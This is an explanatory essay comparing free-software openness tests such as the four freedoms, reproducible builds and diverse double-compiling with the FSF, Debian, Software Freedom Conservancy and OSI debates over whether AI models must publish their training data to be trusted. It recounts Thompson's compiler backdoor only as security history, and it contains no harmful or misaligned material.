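# Free software openness criteria as tests of whether an AI tool can be trusted

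## Why free software advocates link openness to trust

Free software is software that users may run, study, change and share. Richard Stallman, an American programmer, began campaigning for it in 1983. "Free" here refers to liberty, so a free program may still cost money. Advocates also hold that such a program deserves more trust than a secret one, because people other than the developer can inspect how it works and fix what they dislike. In recent years the same reasoning has spread to artificial intelligence. The Open Source Initiative promotes open source AI as a source of "information essential for auditing systems" in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, its 2024 standard for which AI systems may be called open source.

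An AI model differs from a program, though, because nobody writes it line by line and a developer can publish some of its parts while keeping others back. It helps to know what each of the old tests of openness does for software before applying it to a model.

### Source code and the four freedoms

Programmers write source code in languages that look like a mixture of English and algebra. A computer cannot run source code directly, so another program, the compiler, first translates it into an executable, a long series of numbers that the processor carries out as instructions. The translation strips out most of what made the source code readable, such as the programmer's comments and many of the names. When a company ships only the executable, its customers can therefore use the program but can scarcely read it. Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, calls understanding and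 changing a program in this form "forbiddingly hard".

Stallman's GNU Project, which set out in 1984 to build a free operating system, tests a program by four freedoms. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* numbers them from zero:

- freedom 0, to run the program for any purpose
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it
- freedom 2, to pass on copies
- freedom 3, to pass on changed copies

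The GNU Project makes access to source code a precondition for freedoms 1 and 3, which mean little without it. It defines source code as the preferred form for modification, meaning the form the developers themselves edit, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. Publishing the source also does not satisfy freedom 1 if the developer then sells the program on a device that won't run users' modified versions.

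Stallman's objection to proprietary software, meaning software that denies its users any of the four freedoms, is primarily about power rather than trust. With free software, he writes, "the users control the program". With proprietary software, the developer controls the program and, through it, the users, which he considers unjust even if the developer does nothing else wrong. When people ask him about the "advantages" of free software, he objects that the word is too weak for a matter of freedom. The GNU Project's definition has the same emphasis. A program that fails every time it runs can still qualify as free, because its users have permission to fix it.

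For Stallman, protection from a dishonest developer follows from users' control over their software. He argues that power over users tempts developers to abuse it, and he cites products that spy on their owners and the Kindle e-reader, from which Amazon can erase books. The GNU Project's *Your Freedom Needs Free Software* says that users "can't fix these malicious features because they don't have control." Stallman reasons similarly about security, writing that proprietary software has "no security at all in one crucial case—against its developer". If it turned out that nobody could usefully audit some free program, that would count against this benefit of control but not against his claim about justice.

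### Checking that a program matches its source

People can check a program by reading its source, but most run an executable that somebody else compiled. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of a catalogue of free Android apps, notes that users generally have no practical way to verify that the executable came from the published source. A developer could publish clean source and ship an executable built from different code, or an intruder on the developer's build machine could alter the executable without the developer knowing.

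Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether an executable came from its published source code. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. The developer publishes the source, the versions of the tools and the settings, and someone else repeats the compilation on another machine. Both then run their finished files through a cryptographic hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. If the fingerprints match, users don't have to take the developer's word for where the executable came from.

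A mismatch is harder to interpret. According to *Reproducible Builds*, a chapter in the GNU Project's manual for a small compiler named GNU Mes, the cause may be harmless, such as a timestamp or the name of the folder in which someone built the program. Confirming this can take real work, so developers who want reproducible builds find and remove such causes in advance.

This is now routine for much free software. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian, a large volunteer-run distribution of the Linux operating system, "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks any new package that fails to reproduce and any existing one that stops doing so, although Gevers later added that there would be exceptions. Sibaud (2026) reported in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* that, among packages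 that do not depend on a particular type of processor, 23,371 reproduced at that point and 414 did not.

Those figures depend on somebody rebuilding the packages. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds alone bring end users no benefit. Independent verifiers have to rebuild and compare, app stores and package managers have to act on what they find, and very few such verifiers exist. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Reproducible Build* defines a *verified* reproducible build as one that someone independent has reproduced. The F-Droid study found that old apps become harder to rebuild as the tools around them change, even though the catalogue's overall reproducibility rate has risen.

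### Thompson's compiler

Even a perfect match leaves the compiler unexamined. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, addressed this problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), where he described an attack he had built himself.

Thompson began by altering the C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting executable also accepted a password of his choosing. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, here the password. Anyone who glanced through the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he added a second alteration. It made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into any new version of itself that it compiled. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the executable as the official compiler, and deleted both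 alterations from the source. From then on, every login program it compiled carried the backdoor, with "no trace in source anywhere".

A reproducible build would not have exposed Thompson's corrupt compiler, because everyone who used it to rebuild the login program would get the same corrupt executable, with matching fingerprints. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

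The standard reply came 25 years later in Wheeler's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which developed an idea of the programmer Henry Spencer's and gave a formal proof. The method tests a suspect compiler that normally compiles itself and whose source is public. The investigator first compiles the suspect's source with a different compiler. The result will differ bit for bit from the suspect executable, because two compilers rarely produce the same output, but it should *behave* as the source prescribes. The investigator then uses that result to compile the suspect's source again. If the suspect executable matches its source, the second result should be identical to it, bit for bit, because compilers with the same behaviour produced both files from the same source. If the suspect contains something that is missing from its source,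 the two files differ.

To evade the test, an attacker would have to corrupt the other compiler in a way that affects the test, and the investigator can choose that compiler long after the attack. Wheeler ran the test on four compilers, including one that was deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large compiler used in industry. The developers of GNU Mes later applied it to their own compiler, using three versions of GCC on three Linux distributions, and got identical files each time. Wheeler welcomed this result on his web page about the dissertation, but thought it added only limited confidence because the three set-ups had so much in common.

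The same page warns that a pass shows that the source and the executable correspond, which makes the source worth reading again, but not that the compiler is harmless. A compiler with malicious code in plain view in its source would still pass. Wheeler also describes a cruder attack, similar to Thompson's, that did reach the public. In 2015, attackers persuaded iPhone developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, which by one security firm's estimate put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps.

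Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling both require compilation to give the same output every time and to use few enough resources that a stranger can repeat it.

### The parts of a language model

The core of a language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. In pretraining, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model better predicts what comes next. Post-training adjusts them further with more selective material, such as questions with good answers, pairs of answers marked with the one people prefer, and tasks whose results a program can score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A developer who documents only pretraining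 therefore leaves out a good part of what shaped the model.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer can publish into weights, data and pipeline. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. The data are the text and examples used at every stage of training, including any that another model generated. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, which is a weaker form of openness because pages change and disappear. The pipeline is the code, settings and procedures that turn the data into weights, including data filtering and post-training. Developers have not agreed on its limits, such as whether it includes training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

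Most well-known models fall into one of three groups. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 are closed, and users reach them only through the company's servers. Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Mistral Large 3 are open-weight models, which means anyone can download the weights but the developer withholds the training data and pipeline. Fully open models, such as the Swiss Apertus and the Olmo series from the American institute Ai2, come with their weights, pipeline and all or nearly all of their training data. The second Olmo report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes weights alone as only the "final" products of a complex development process and insufficient for many kinds of research. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 extended its releases to "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency".

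Model weights, like an executable, are numbers that a machine can run but a person can hardly read. The training data and pipeline correspond to source code, and training corresponds to compiling. The analogy fails for modification, because someone who wants to change a program edits its source code, whereas someone who wants to change a model often starts from the finished weights and trains them a little more. Either the weights or the data and pipeline could therefore count as a model's preferred form for modification, and people who agree about software disagree about which of these a developer owes the public.

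### What the step from openness to trust requires

Auditability is how far an outsider can check claims about a model and find its faults. Trustworthiness is whether the model behaves as its user needs, including under conditions nobody tested. Suppose a clinic uses a model to translate discharge instructions, and in a few rare constructions the model drops the word "not". The model is untrustworthy for that job. Publishing every file would not change that, but it would improve the odds that somebody notices the fault before a patient is harmed. A closed model could translate flawlessly for years, but the clinic would have no way of finding out why, or whether it will go on doing so.

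The argument that a program or model deserves trust because anyone may inspect it depends on five separate claims, and some can be true of a given program or model while others are false.

1. The label "open" is accurate. The GNU Project classes a program as nonfree if it lacks any one of the four freedoms, which leaves little room for argument. With a model, a developer can publish the weights alone and still use the word.
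2. The published source produced the thing you run. Otherwise a reviewer is studying the wrong object. For a model the counterpart of a reproducible build is a provenance check, a test of whether the published weights really came from the published data and pipeline.
3. Reading it reveals faults. Thompson conceded that even a casual reader would have grown suspicious of his first alteration while it still stood in the compiler's source. The training data of a large model run to more text than anyone could read, and its weights are not text at all.
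4. Enough people look. Permission to read a program protects nobody until someone uses it, and the familiar argument that many eyes will find every bug takes the eyes for granted.
5. Faults found can be fixed. Freedoms 1 and 3 allow a user to repair a program and hand the repair to everyone else, and most security repairs to software touch only a few lines. A model has no such lines to edit, so mending it means changing the weights, either by further training or by training it again from the beginning.

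## The case for requiring the training data

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit that Stallman founded in 1985 to support the GNU Project, does not count an open-weight model as free if its developer withholds the training data. Debian's developers debated a similar rule in 2025. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports free software projects, has described an ideal system that would meet even stricter conditions.

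### The Free Software Foundation's criteria

The argument for requiring the training data starts from the changes a user may want to make to a model. Suppose the clinic's translation model drops the word "not" because its training data contained a batch of bad translations. The clinic's programmers could use the weights alone to train the model further on correct examples and test whether the fault goes away. If they also had the data and the training pipeline, they could find the bad translations, delete them and retrain the model. The developer can do either, but a user who has only the weights depends on the developer for the retraining, which is the kind of dependence Stallman set out to end.

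Bruce Schneier, a security expert, writes that for a neural network, "the training data is the source code". FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes him alongside Bruce Perens, the programmer credited with the original Open Source Definition. Perens thinks AI doesn't need its own definition, because one can apply the original to both the system's software and its training data, treating the data as source code.

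The FSF reached much the same conclusion but relied less on the analogy. *Free Software Supporter* (2024), its monthly newsletter, summarised a preliminary statement that an FSF working group published in October 2024. Under the statement, a machine learning application is free only if its software is free and its training data and related scripts also respect the four freedoms. Freedoms 2 and 3 cover passing on copies, so a developer who published every document in the training data would still fail if users lacked permission to redistribute them.

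In a February 2025 talk, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, FSF executive director Kooyman and licensing manager Siewicz said that the parts of a machine learning system that are not software have no equivalent of source code. Someone who wants to study or change a model may need the training data, the testing data, the model's structure and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights. Kooyman and Siewicz therefore asked what users need to control their own computing, and answered that the training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain the model from scratch, not just add to its training. They also said that they were not machine learning experts and that the work was unfinished.

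In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a supporter also argued that most of the work on many models seems to lie in collecting and curating the data, so outsiders who never see the data have no natural way to contribute to that work.

The FSF makes one allowance, for developers who have valid moral reasons to withhold training data, for example because the data are patients' medical records. It would still call the application nonfree, but says that using it "could be ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job that is vital for society, such as diagnosing disease. In the passage that FOSS Force quotes, the FSF adds that the application's software must be free and that users must receive it in a form that supports incremental training, retraining differently from scratch, or both. These conditions protect the user's ability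 to change the application but do not require anyone to test its diagnoses, although a hospital that cannot see the training data has more reason than most to want such tests. The allowance may not be settled, since Kooyman and Siewicz listed the morality of using a model without available training data among their open questions.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) does not seem to have published final criteria. PulseAugur's *Free Software Foundation defines criteria for freedom in machine learning*, an automated news summary from June 2026, reports that the working group had finished and that the FSF was drafting a formal definition. Under the draft, a free application would also have to include its weights, and users could redistribute them. The December issue of the FSF's *Free Software Supporter* (2026) does not list a finished definition among its leading items.

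### Licences that restrict uses

The FSF's fullest list of what users need comes from an April 2026 post in which its licensing manager called "Responsible AI" licences, or RAIL, nonfree and unethical. These licences let people use a model but prohibit a list of harmful applications, such as surveillance and crime prediction. Volunteers from several academic institutions run the steering committee behind them. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the post at length.

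The post argues that users can control their computing only if they have the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code of the software for training, testing and running it. RAIL licences do not require developers to supply any of these. A company could release a model under such a licence, keep its data and pipeline secret, and advertise the model as responsible. The FSF objects that the company would then have as much power over its users as before.

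The restrictions also break freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* makes the older, practical case against such restrictions. A computer system combines hundreds of components from different authors. If each author could forbid the uses they disliked, users would have to check many licences before every task, and the GNU Project expects that most would give up and use proprietary systems instead.

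A reader on Slashdot objected that governments hold large amounts of data that the public lacks, and can use AI to destroy privacy or arm drones, causing irreversible harm. The FSF's alternatives include public support for free tools and strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it free. These would not stop such a government, and probably no other licence would either.

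None of this has much to do with whether a model works. Another Slashdot reader recalled that Java's licence for years excluded safety-critical uses, and wondered whether its makers feared lawsuits or did not trust the software enough for such work. A restriction based on distrust of the software would be useful information for a clinic, but a ban on crime prediction concerns what the clinic may do with the model, not how well the model translates.

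### Debian's 2025 proposal

Debian sorts software by the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG). Programs that meet the guidelines can enter "main", the part of its archive that makes up the free operating system. Free programs that depend on something nonfree go into "contrib", and Debian keeps a separate "non-free" section. According to Debian's background notes to a later proposal, some developers wrote an unofficial policy after a heated argument about where AI models belong.

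In April 2025 the Debian developer Mo Zhou proposed settling the matter by general resolution, a vote open to all the project's developers. Under Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), a model released under a free licence but "without original training data or program" would not comply with the guidelines and could not enter main. Eight developers seconded the proposal. It left open whether such models could go into non-free.

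Zhou acknowledged that giving away a useful model is generous, considering what it costs to train. But Debian exists to create a free operating system, and Zhou argued that a generous gift can still fall short of the high standard in its guidelines. In an appendix that Debian published with the proposal, Zhou admitted that hardly any existing model useful enough to ship would qualify for main. When the free software movement began, one person could write a program such as the text editor Emacs and then declare it free, but volunteers cannot easily train a large model. They might therefore define a free AI that they have no means of making, which Zhou called a temporary paradox. Zhou expected little harm to users, who already download models from elsewhere, and noted that Debian's mirrors, the servers that carry copies of its archive, would not have to store files of more than ten gigabytes.

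Supporters interpreted the text differently. Jackson (2025), in *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, took it to mean that both the training data and the training software must be in Debian main, which would make the requirement much stricter. geofft (2025) pointed out in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, that much publicly available text has no free licence. A developer may believe that the law permits training on such text, but Debian could not put it in main. On Jackson's reading, even a fully open model would fail if its developer had trained it on ordinary web pages. geofft also cites the developer Stefano Zacchiroli, who had asked whether Debian should include the datasets in its source packages, build special storage for them, or point to somebody else's server.

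Thorsten Glaser responded with a stricter text, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. For a model to enter Debian's main archive, everything used to train it would have to be available, auditable and under a free licence, and the training software would have to be in main too. Debian would then either train the model itself while building the package, or rely on a training process reproducible enough that a separate rebuild gives the same model. Glaser would accept small bitwise differences if experts judged that they did not affect how the model works.

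Glaser also wanted Debian to treat a generative model's output as a derivative work of its training data, one that inherits the licence conditions of its sources. A program written with the help of a nonfree model could then never enter main. geofft thought this hugely impractical, because so many contributors already use coding assistants that Debian would have to check every project it packages for their use. geofft also warned that the rule could harm free software, whose authors often study how a proprietary product behaves and write a compatible replacement. They rely on the law not treating that replacement as derivative.

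*Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, a post to a Debian mailing list, raised the most awkward objection for Zhou. Its writer runs a spam filter called rspamd, which contains two small machine learning models. Users correct the filter's mistakes by feeding it more emails, and each correction changes the model. Many users, including the writer, do not keep all the emails. In this case the weights are the preferred form for modification, and the writer thought that a filter trained this way should count as free software if its owner distributed it.

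The author would still publish any scripts and training data that remained. On that principle a developer shares everything it has, so the exception does not cover a company that keeps its training data but withholds it. Allbery (2025) was wary of extending the exception to people who delete their data in order to qualify. Somebody else in the thread asked whether it is any less bad when a developer wants to share the data but cannot because of unclear licences. These distinctions matter for judging a developer's behaviour, but an auditor cannot read the data whether the developer deleted it, lost it or had no right to share it.

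Zhou withdrew the proposal, so Debian's developers have never voted on whether a model without its training data is free. Debian's page about the proposal doesn't list a reason for the withdrawal.

### Freedom, copyright and trust

Most of the FSF's case concerns freedom, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

Another part of the case is about copyright. In March 2026 the FSF complained that Anthropic's training data had included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about Stallman. The FSF holds the copyright and had released it under a licence that requires derivative works to stay free. According to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), the FSF urged Anthropic and other developers to give users their trained models, training settings and source code. The strength of that demand depends on what the licence covers and whether a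 model counts as a derivative work, not on how the model behaves. Glaser's rule about generated output rests on the same kind of legal premise.

Openness criteria bear on trust when they require that outsiders be able to check an AI tool. In the *FSF Bulletin Spring 2022* (2022), the Free Software Foundation (FSF) argued that laws on automated systems are hard to enforce when outsiders may not inspect the software, because the organisation using it "ends up policing its own actions". Glaser's requirement that the data be auditable and the model rebuildable has the same purpose. So does the FSF's complaint that the Open Source AI Definition, which asks for a description of the training data rather than the data itself, does not require reproducibility. The FSF called this omission an "especially fatal oversight".

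Part of the strict position is unnecessary if the aim is trust. Someone who searches the training data for bad translations has to be able to read them but does not need permission to republish them, so auditability depends much more on access to the data than on free licences. Zhou's worry about cost also matters less for trust than for freedom, because volunteers who could never afford to retrain a large model may still be able to search its data.

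### What advocates do in practice

Few people who hold the strict position can follow it yet. The Software Freedom Conservancy convened a committee in 2022, after Microsoft's GitHub launched its coding assistant Copilot. It published the committee's conclusions in October 2024 as *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming*. The committee's ideal assistant consists only of free software. Its makers identify all the training data and publish them under a free licence, and the assistant alerts the programmer when its output repeats a passage from the data, so that the programmer can add the right licence notice. The Conservancy said at the time that the public could not reproduce any available system. But it was more hopeful than Zhou about cost, and wrote that hardware was now powerful enough to rebuild large language models repeatedly.

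The Conservancy chose not to write a definition because it thought companies would use any minimum standard to declare their products free enough. One of its conditions, that the ideal assistant serve only to create free software, would also be strange in a licence because it would restrict uses, as RAIL licences do.

The Software Freedom Conservancy had decided by November 2025 that banning AI tools was not a good strategy on its own (*Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS*, 2026). Its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, issued in June 2026, gives contributors 14 pieces of advice. The Conservancy still considers writing proprietary software antisocial, and it says that no system meets its 2024 ideal, which it now calls the "Impossible Dream". But it accepts using an AI tool, even a proprietary one, as "an appropriate strategic compromise" where the tool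 can "massively accelerate" improvements to free software. It points out that free software developers have relied on proprietary tools for nearly fifty years.

The Conservancy relies on people for protection. It says contributors should spend substantial time reviewing the tool's output and should understand it in depth. They should disclose, in machine-readable form, which system and version they used and how it helped. They should also save their prompts and notes and archive them as if they were part of the contribution's source code. This extends an old free software habit to new material, and it lets a reviewer who cannot inspect the model at least see what the user asked it to do.

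The compromise has helped more people get into locked devices, which the Conservancy values. Gingerich (2026) writes on its blog, in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, that a growing number of people report getting into devices designed to prevent their owners from modifying them, and that nearly all of them mention help from an AI system.

Debian's developers voted on the use of such tools in August 2026, ranking eight options and "none of the above" in order of preference. An option first had to beat "none of the above". The outright ban needed three times as many votes as that default because it would have changed Debian's founding Social Contract. Debian then compared the remaining options in pairs, and an option that beat each of the others would win. The table gives the results against "none of the above", taken from Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

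| Option | What it would do | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No LLM contributions | Forbid them in the Social Contract | 144–257 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Ask contributors to disclose significant AI help | 267–139 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Ask contributors to avoid AI; require disclosure | 176–230 |
| 4. Accept for Debian-specific work | Put responsibility on the submitter; ask for labels | 259–146 |
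| 5. Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit; encourage disclosure | 281–126 |
| 6. A cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI where practical | 276–133 |
| 7. Created by humans | Allow AI for research but bar its output | 213–192 |
| 8. Avoid on climate grounds | State a position against use without banning it | 225–176 |

Option 5 won, beating its closest rival, option 2, by 203 votes to 148 and the ban by 287 to 115. Contributors must understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, and they are responsible for its quality and legality. Debian encourages them to disclose their use of AI but does not require it. It takes no position on whether the output is copyrightable or derives from copyrighted works.

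The vote was about the tools that contributors use, not the models that Debian distributes, so it did not settle Zhou's question. Three of the eight developers who had seconded Zhou's proposal, Timo Röhling, Matthias Urlichs and Christian Kastner, also seconded option 5. Seconding an option only helps to put it on the ballot, and some developers seconded several. Still, a developer can consistently want strict rules for what Debian calls free and loose rules for how volunteers work.

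All eight options, including the bans, would have treated a patch written with a fully open model the same as one written with a closed model. When Debian's developers had to decide how far to rely on AI-assisted code, they argued about copyright, quality, community and the climate, and the winning text relies on people reading the code.

Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points to the weakness in that choice. It cites an OX Security analysis of more than 300 software repositories, 50 of them with AI tools in use, which found that the models' code was no worse line for line than people's. The problem was the amount of code, because a team under pressure to keep up cuts back on reading and testing first.

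## The case for describing the training data instead of publishing it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is an American nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition, which many people treat as the authority on what counts as open source software. It agrees with the Free Software Foundation that people need the same four freedoms with AI as with programs, but the two disagree about how much training data a developer must publish. The OSI's Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), which its board approved in October 2024, lets developers describe data they cannot share.

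### What the definition requires

Version 1.0 applies the four freedoms to AI systems. As with software, users need the preferred form for modification to exercise them. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative divides that form into three parts:

- parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, on terms that the OSI approves
- code, meaning the complete source code for training and running the system, including the steps that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence
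- data information, meaning enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system"

The data information must include a complete description of all the training data, including where they came from, what they cover, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. The developer must also list all training data that are publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them. In an earlier draft, the OSI said only that the information "may include" most of these details.

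A developer who publishes only part of a system has the same duties. For example, anyone who advertises "open source weights" must also supply the code used to train them and information about the training data.

Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by the legal limits on sharing them.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
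|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, change and pass on | Share the data |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while they stay online | Say in full where to get them |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, perhaps by paying | Say in full where to get them |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot share for a reason it can explain, such as patients' records | Describe them in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients |

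The FAQ is stricter than the definition about open data. The definition calls for descriptions and lists but doesn't explicitly require developers to share any data, so a developer who read only the definition could reasonably supply a list of web addresses.

### Why the OSI does not require the data themselves

The OSI rejects the comparison between training data and source code. Programmers write the Linux kernel's source code, and others can read it, change it and reliably rebuild the kernel from it. A language model instead acquires its behaviour during training, often in ways its makers can neither predict nor explain. According to the FAQ, volunteers who helped draft the definition concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more than access to the data for modifying a model.

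A contributor to *Training data access*, a thread on the OSI's forum, argued that training data are separate from the model, whereas source code is a form of the program and describes it completely. Someone who had read all the training data would still not know how the model reaches a particular answer. The contributor also worried that if open source status depended on the data, everyone who included the model in another program would have to keep a possibly enormous dataset available, in case the original host took it down.

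This is a good argument against calling the data source code, but data can be useful to an auditor without being source code. The programmers at the clinic with the faulty translation model could search its training data for bad translations without knowing how the model turned them into errors. *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, a complaint on the forum, quotes Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, as saying at a 2024 conference that data are "essential for understanding and studying the system", though not the preferred form for modifying it. The complaint was that a definition cannot promise freedom to study a system while allowing data that nobody outside may study. The OSI answers in the FAQ that a detailed description lets users understand the system's biases. That is plausible for broad biases, such as a shortage of elderly patients, but much less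 so for a batch of bad translations, which the description would mention only if the developer had already noticed it.

The OSI's legal argument is stronger. Many laws let a developer train on data but not republish it. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives several examples. Patients may agree to let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to publication. Exceptions in European copyright law permit training on copyrighted works but not redistributing them. Countries also disagree about what is in the public domain, and a very large dataset will nearly always contain some copyrighted material by accident. The OSI does not think a model should lose its open source status when such material is discovered.

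If developers had to publish all their training data, few useful models would qualify as open source. An article on All Things Open warns that such a duty could also force developers to break copyright law, but they could always give up the label instead. In the OSI's view, requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a "tiny" niche of models that developers can train on open data alone. Medical AI could hardly be open source at all. Under the OSAID, open and proprietary developers can train on the same kinds of data. Users can combine the published code with private data of their own, or leave out the unshareable data and retrain on the rest. The OSI adds that its software definition also made reproducible builds possible without requiring them, and that other organisations are free to set stricter standards.

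The size of the niche would depend on whether the data must be freely licensed or merely available. Cassel (2024) reports in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* that the French company Pleias had just released more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text, and that Ai2 was already publishing its models' training data. In *The Missing Third Leg*, the Debian developer Sam Johnston agrees with the OSI that insisting on open licences would exclude too many models, and he would require only that people can get the data. Another participant in the same discussion described a model built on satellite images that anyone can download for free from a government server but nobody may redistribute. Johnston's rule would seem to admit this model, which a strict open-data rule would exclude.

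For web pages and satellite images, Johnston and the OSI want nearly the same thing, a pointer to data that outsiders can fetch. They disagree about data that outsiders cannot obtain, which an auditor would also have to take on trust.

### Which models passed

The OSI's board wanted positive examples drawn from current practice, so in 2024 volunteers reviewed 13 systems whose makers described them as open. The Open Source Initiative reported these results in its account of the drafting:

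- Passed: Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (both from the LLM360 project), and T5 (Google)
- Would pass with different licences or legal terms: BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon
- Failed: Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft) and Mixtral (Mistral)

These results are weak evidence about the final definition. Most of the volunteers could not find the documents they needed to finish their reviews. They worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, and the looser wording about data dates from that period. Three of Pythia's four reviewers belonged to EleutherAI, and LLM360 certified its own models. None of the five models that passed is a medical model, although medicine is the OSI's main example of why describing data should be enough.

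The OSI says the results are a learning exercise, not certifications. Because the volunteers had difficulties, it decided to keep approving legal terms, as it does for software, and not to review individual AI systems. So nobody at the OSI checks whether a developer who claims the label has supplied adequate data information.

### The disputed votes on training data

The decision not to require the data came from votes in early 2024. The OSI formed four groups, totaling 32 volunteers, to examine Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, a library of computer vision software. The volunteers voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share each system. The OSI's tabulation rated training code and model parameters "required", data preprocessing code "likely required" and training datasets "maybe required". The next draft included only the components rated "required" or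 "likely required". The OSI has since said that it chose this cutoff arbitrarily, to test whether a definition without the datasets would let in systems that were clearly not open source.

Critics later noticed that the Llama 2 group, unlike the others, could cast negative votes, which cancelled other people's positive ones. One critic wrote in *We heard you*, another forum thread, that two Meta employees sat in this group and that one of them, a lawyer, always voted against requiring data. The thread also contains a count of 27 votes for requiring training datasets. Johnston held that without the negative votes the result favoured requiring the data. The OSI says that the result did not change when it removed those votes and recounted the rest.

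Neither count proves much. Volunteers could vote several times, the threshold was arbitrary, and, according to Johnston, the OSI admitted in September 2024 that the results were never meant to be scientific, representative or democratic. That admission weakens both his appeal to the votes and the OSI's. But the OSI's FAQ still cites the groups' view of the data as a reason for its rule. The OSI's case would be stronger if it relied on the legal argument alone.

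Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected to the demand for existing examples. He thought it gave more influence to people who would gain financially if the OSI declared their systems open source, and that the OSI should have published recommendations instead of a definition. The OSI's own account partly supports him. It records that reviewers were testing whether a rule that did not require the datasets would admit Pythia, whose data faced a legal challenge in the United States, while still excluding Grok, Phi and Llama. A definition fitted to known cases may classify new ones badly. Still, models from Meta, Microsoft and X all failed, so the largest companies gained little from the process.

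### What "substantially equivalent" means

The FAQ explains "skilled person" by its legal meaning, someone with the knowledge and experience to perform a certain duty, but does not explain "substantially equivalent". That term could mean that two models score about the same on standard tests, or that they also make the same mistakes.

One critic, in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, wanted the OSI to demonstrate that training from the description and training from the original data produce the same weights. This goes beyond what the definition guarantees, and the OSI says that even developers struggle to repeat their own training with the original data. It would be fairer to ask for a stated test, with a list of tasks and a limit on how much the results may differ. Without one, there is no way under the definition to settle a disagreement between a developer and an auditor about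 whether a description is detailed enough.

An equivalent model may also be of little use to an auditor. Suppose the clinic followed the description of its translation model's data and trained a replacement on its own patients' letters. The new data would probably not include the bad batch of translations, so the replacement would handle "not" correctly. But the clinic would still not know what went wrong with the old model or what else the bad batch had affected. A participant in Johnston's thread pointed out a similar problem for researchers, who cannot tell whether a change to the training code improved the model if they also had to use different data.

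The same critic's argument that nobody can remove unsuitable data from a dataset they do not have is only partly right. A user can exclude all the unshareable data by training without it, but cannot remove one faulty batch and keep the rest.

### Perens, Brock and the single label

Amanda Brock, a former OSI board member who runs the nonprofit OpenUK, agrees with Bruce Perens that AI does not need its own definition of open source. Perens told Cassel that a separate definition would encourage others to write their own, "maybe even one per company". Brock later gave FOSS Force the example of a Meta-sponsored report with its own made-up definitions of open source AI and open source software. In the same article, Perens said that the OSAID was supposed to reduce openwashing, the practice of calling something open source when it is not, but that openwashing was still the problem a year later.

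This is a fair complaint about the definition's influence, but it does not show that the rule on data is wrong. The OSI acted quickly partly because companies were already misusing the term. Carlo Piana, an OSI board member, told Cassel that the definition leaves room for change because people do not yet know enough about what it takes to modify a language model.

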